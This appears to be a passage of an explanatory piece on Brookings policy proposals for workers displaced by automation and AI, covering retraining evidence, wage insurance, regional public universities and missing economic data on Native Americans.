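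Muro and colleagues proposed a Universal Adjustment Benefit, a single programme for all "displaced" workers. These are people whose employer closes, moves or eliminates their position, whatever the cause. People who resigned or had never had a job would not qualify, so the benefit is very different from a universal basic income despite the similar name.

Presidents Clinton and Obama had already proposed a universal programme for displaced workers, and Muro had called for rethinking the existing schemes in *Maladjusted*, a 2017 Brookings article he wrote with Joseph Parilla.

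The benefit would have three components. The first is career counselling, which is cheap. Studies have found that it raises earnings and shortens unemployment. Most workers have to apply for it, so many never get it. Under the proposal, the government would enrol every displaced worker automatically.

The second component is retraining for people who can't find work with the skills they have. Muro and colleagues wanted local employers involved, because a course is only worth a displaced worker's time if it leads to a job nearby. The third component, income support, would give people enough to live on while they trained. Unemployment insurance covered fewer than half of unemployed Americans and replaced, on average, less than half of recipients' pay, which pushed people to take the first job they could find.

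Most of the terms came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The training figures in the table are for 2015.

| | Trade Adjustment Assistance | General programmes | Proposed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Workers displaced by foreign competition | Many displaced workers, but not all | All displaced workers |
| Training | More than half of participants received it | 12% of participants received it | Available to all who need it |
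| Income support | 18 months after unemployment insurance ends | Unemployment insurance only, for as little as 12 weeks in some states | For the whole course, up to at least two years |
| Moving costs | Up to $1,500 | Usually nothing | A larger payment, possibly a tax credit of up to $15,000 |

A machinist who loses a job because of imports can draw support for 104 weeks, long enough to finish an 18-month course. In a state that pays unemployment insurance for 26 weeks, a machinist replaced by a robot would run out of money a third of the way through the same course, but could finish it under the proposal.

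Muro and colleagues did not put a price on the benefit. They pointed out that the United States spent only 0.1 percent of GDP on getting unemployed people back to work, less than any other OECD country except Mexico and less than half its own share in 1985. But a programme on this scale would be expensive. Employers displaced 7.4 million American workers between 2013 and 2015, or about 2.5 million a year. If a fifth of them spent a year in training on $400 a week, the income support would cost about $10 billion a year, although unemployment insurance would already pay some of that. By comparison, the main federal training programme spends about $500 million a year on training vouchers, according to Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*

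### The record of retraining

That money would be hard to justify if retraining doesn't work, and retraining has a poor record in the United States. Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million periods of participation in the main federal programme, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Among participants with sufficiently complete records, 45 percent returned to their previous industry and 27 percent to their previous occupation.

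The researchers also scored how each participant's situation had changed, on a scale from −1 to 1, giving equal weight to changes in pay and in how routine the person's work was. The median was 0.01, so the typical participant ended up about where they had started. Even this is probably too favourable, because the calculation leaves out people with no recorded earnings afterwards.

This is stronger evidence against the current programme than against training, because only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Most of the rest had lighter help, such as job-search assistance. Apprenticeships had the best results, which supports the advice to involve employers, although people who choose them may differ from those who don't.

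The trade scheme is a better test because many more of its participants trained. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reviews the evidence. In a 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department, the research firm Mathematica followed workers for four years. By then, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers who had not joined, but they had not made up for the pay they lost while training. Counting the cost of the services as well, Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

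Four years, during a deep recession, may have been too short for the training to pay off. The economist Benjamin Hyman later used 20 years of census data to compare similar workers who did and did not get help. He could do this because some Labor Department investigators approved far more applications than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on who happened to handle the case. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during the course but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded in states where courses were short.

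Hyman's result is the best reply to the objection about cost, because it addresses the main weakness of the earlier evaluation, that people who join a scheme may differ from those who don't. It is evidence for the long courses with income support that the Brookings team proposed. It doesn't show that a programme for millions would do as well, since good courses and suitable jobs might both run short.

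The evidence is also good for wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and below the age of 50, when they became eligible under the trade scheme. Wage insurance raised eligible workers' total earnings by $18,000 over four years and returned more to the government than it cost. Muro and colleagues recommended it for all displaced workers. On this evidence, they should have made it central to the new benefit, but they wrote only that it "might" become part of it.

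### Who would still miss out?

The case for making the benefit universal has grown stronger since 2019. Equitable Growth cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Yet the trade scheme covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and those who qualified could still wait months or years for help.

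Proving that AI caused a job loss would probably be harder still. If an insurer introduced a chatbot, lost customers and moved a call centre abroad in the same year, no official could say with confidence which of these caused a particular clerk to lose her job. Equitable Growth also considers it perverse to give a well-paid professional displaced by AI much more help than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason.

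Congress let the trade scheme lapse in 2022, which removed much of the inequality between the two groups by ending the extra help for newly displaced factory workers. Maxim had wanted to extend that help to everyone else.

The proposal helps only people who lose a job, so a graduate who never gets a first office job would receive nothing. This problem is easier to see now, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed occupations have suffered mostly from reduced hiring.

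The other problem is knowing what to train people for. Muro and colleagues wanted to direct them to work that resists automation, and preferred courses in quantitative, digital or technology skills. A packaging machine operator, whose job had a rating of 100 percent in January, might reasonably have learned programming, but in November Webb's scores put programmers among the occupations most exposed to AI. Elsewhere in the chapter, the team more cautiously wrote that social skills might be in greater demand than "narrower technical skills such as programming". Jacobs and Canedy's score has the same problem, because it counts a move into less routine work as a success even if the new job is more exposed to AI.

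### Low-paid work and struggling places

Some displaced workers would end up in low-paid service jobs however good their training. Muro and colleagues proposed a larger Earned Income Tax Credit for these workers, a federal payment that tops up the income of low-paid workers. The credit was worth up to $6,300 a year to families with children, but much less to people without them, including older workers whose children had grown up. The team wanted to raise the credit for people without children and to pay it monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. They also wanted states to require employers to set schedules at least two weeks ahead, since many shop and restaurant workers could not predict their hours or pay.

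Their main proposal for places was to concentrate federal money. The federal government tended to give small grants to many struggling areas, few of which had much chance of recovery. The team suggested choosing about ten medium-sized metropolitan areas by competition and giving each a large package of research funding, infrastructure and tax benefits. These "growth poles" would help the surrounding regions. This might well work better than spreading the money thinly, but a competition favours places with capable local governments, and towns far from any winner would benefit little.

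According to Brookings' *Which city economies did COVID-19 damage first?*, Muro, Maxim and Whiton were among the first to project which cities the pandemic would make most vulnerable. Brookings' *The places a COVID-19 recession will likely hit hardest*, from March 2020, used a method similar to that of the automation reports. It measured the share of each area's workers in five industries that Mark Zandi of Moody's had identified as high-risk.

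The five industries, which included oil and gas, transport and leisure, employed more than 24.2 million people. Midland, an oil town in Texas, was the most exposed metropolitan area, with 42 percent of its workers in these industries. Las Vegas was the most exposed large city. Elkhart, which had scored high in both automation reports, was one of the three least exposed places in the country. But the method treated all other industries as safe, and the article warned that a deep recession would also spread to manufacturing, construction and retail.

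A companion Brookings article, *The robots are ready as the COVID-19 recession spreads*, argued that recessions also speed up automation. When revenue falls, wages take up more of a firm's budget, so it lays off less-skilled workers and later replaces them with machines and more skilled staff. The article cited the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who found that routine occupations accounted for 88 percent of the jobs lost in three recent recessions.

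That figure alone doesn't show that machines took the jobs, because factories, which employ many routine workers, also cut staff when people buy fewer cars. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn's more convincing study of almost 100 million job advertisements found that after the 2008 recession, employers in the worst-hit cities were replacing routine workers with a mix of technology and more skilled people. If the pattern holds, the first part of the 2019 agenda, keeping the economy near full employment, would also give workers more time to adjust.

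### Regional public universities

Maxim's next proposal for struggling places used regional public universities, which many of those places already had. These are four-year state universities that are neither flagships nor major research centres. In *Restoring Regional Public Universities for Recovery in the Great Lakes*, Maxim and Muro (2020) found that those around the Great Lakes taught more in-state and transfer students than the flagships and research universities did, but had falling enrolment.

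A year later, Maxim and Muro (2021) proposed a national plan in *Supporting Distressed Communities by Strengthening Regional Public Universities*. Maxim told Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, that research universities already drew interest as a source of new technology hubs and that Democrats increasingly agreed on funding community colleges. He said regional public universities, which fall between the two, had little support in Washington, in part because think tanks seldom hired their graduates.

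Under the plan, the federal government would give each eligible university between $25 million and $50 million over five years. The university would spend the money on its surroundings, for example on broadband, local schools or help for new businesses. Brookings' summary of the plan explains which universities would qualify. The median family income nearby had to be at least 30 percent below a benchmark, which was the state median in richer states and the national median in poorer ones. In other words, the benchmark was always the higher of the two:

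*cutoff* = 0.7 × max(*state median*, *national median*)

If the national median were $80,000, the cutoff would be $70,000 in a state with a median of $100,000 and $56,000 in a state with a median of $60,000. The rule therefore includes both poor areas of expensive states and places that look average only because their whole state is poor.

The proposal identified 141 universities in 34 states and Puerto Rico. Grants to all of them would cost between $3.5 billion and $7 billion. Maxim and Muro estimated that a $50 million grant would raise $4 million to $17 million in state and federal income tax, so those taxes would not cover the cost of the plan.

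The case for it depends on whether the universities help their regions. Places with one have historically had faster job growth and higher incomes, but states may have put universities in places that were already doing well. Closing one would still do harm. Maxim compared a closure to the loss of a coal mine or factory that was the town's largest employer, and added that adults who couldn't move away would lose their main affordable way to get a degree.

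Jim Costa, a Democrat, and Bruce Westerman, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress that drew on the plan and offered grants of up to $50 million, according to Brookings' *New legislation and research reaffirm the importance of regional public universities*.

The plan also exempted public colleges in the same county as Tribal land from the income test. The US government had taken large amounts of land from Native Americans to establish public higher education, and the plan treated support for Native education and economies as a resulting obligation. But a college in the same county doesn't necessarily serve Native students well, so much would depend on how it spent the money.

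### Native workers and missing data

In the January 2019 report, Muro and colleagues had already estimated American Indian workers' average automation potential at 45 percent, between the figures for Hispanic and Black workers. That figure appears in the summary but not in the later passage comparing racial groups. The report's chart of occupations by race shows white, Black, Hispanic and Asian workers separately and groups everyone else under "Other", so it doesn't show which jobs made Native workers more exposed than average.

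A national average would be of little use to a Tribal government. If a Tribe's largest employer is a casino hotel, its workers would look highly exposed by the January ratings but barely exposed to AI by the November scores. The results would differ again for a Tribe that depends on forestry.

Maxim has since made the exclusion of Native Americans from economic data one of his main subjects, according to his Brookings profile. The simplest reason for the gaps is that national surveys reach few Native people. In January 2022, Native American unemployment was 11.1 percent, compared with 4.4 percent for the country as a whole. Suppose a survey had produced the Native figure by interviewing 600 workers chosen at random. The standard error would be

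√(0.111 × 0.889 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The gap with the national rate is far too large to be an accident of sampling. But if the rate fell to 10 percent the next month, nobody could tell whether Native workers were doing better or the survey had simply reached different people. Figures for a single Tribe would be less reliable still.

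Even with more interviews, surveys would still have to settle whom to count as Native. Many Native people also identify as white, Black or Hispanic, and a table with one row for each race may put them under "two or more races" or "Hispanic". If 1,000 people in a county identify as Native and 600 of them also report another race, a row for "American Indian alone" contains only 400. Citizenship of a Tribal nation is a separate matter. It is a legal status that each nation grants under its own rules, so a question about race can't measure it. Maxim has written about how federal data misrepresent Native identity, and about what states and regions could do to improve the data on Tribal nations and their citizens.

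These gaps affect policy. The university plan identified distressed places by median family income, and the automation reports ranked places by occupational mix. Either method can overlook a Tribal community if the surrounding county's figures hide it or if the survey reached too few of its members.

Maxim has also studied how federal investment and funding cuts affect Tribal communities, and has argued that the government should reform how it funds Tribal nations. He has written about Native workers' access to remote work and about Native community development financial institutions, which serve people and businesses that ordinary banks often neglect. He has proposed ways to support Native students and the colleges that serve them, and to repair the lasting harm from federal Indian boarding schools.

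The January 2019 report discussed "places left behind" mainly as areas that needed outside help, but in his 2025 lecture in Las Vegas, Maxim treated Tribal communities as places such areas could learn from.
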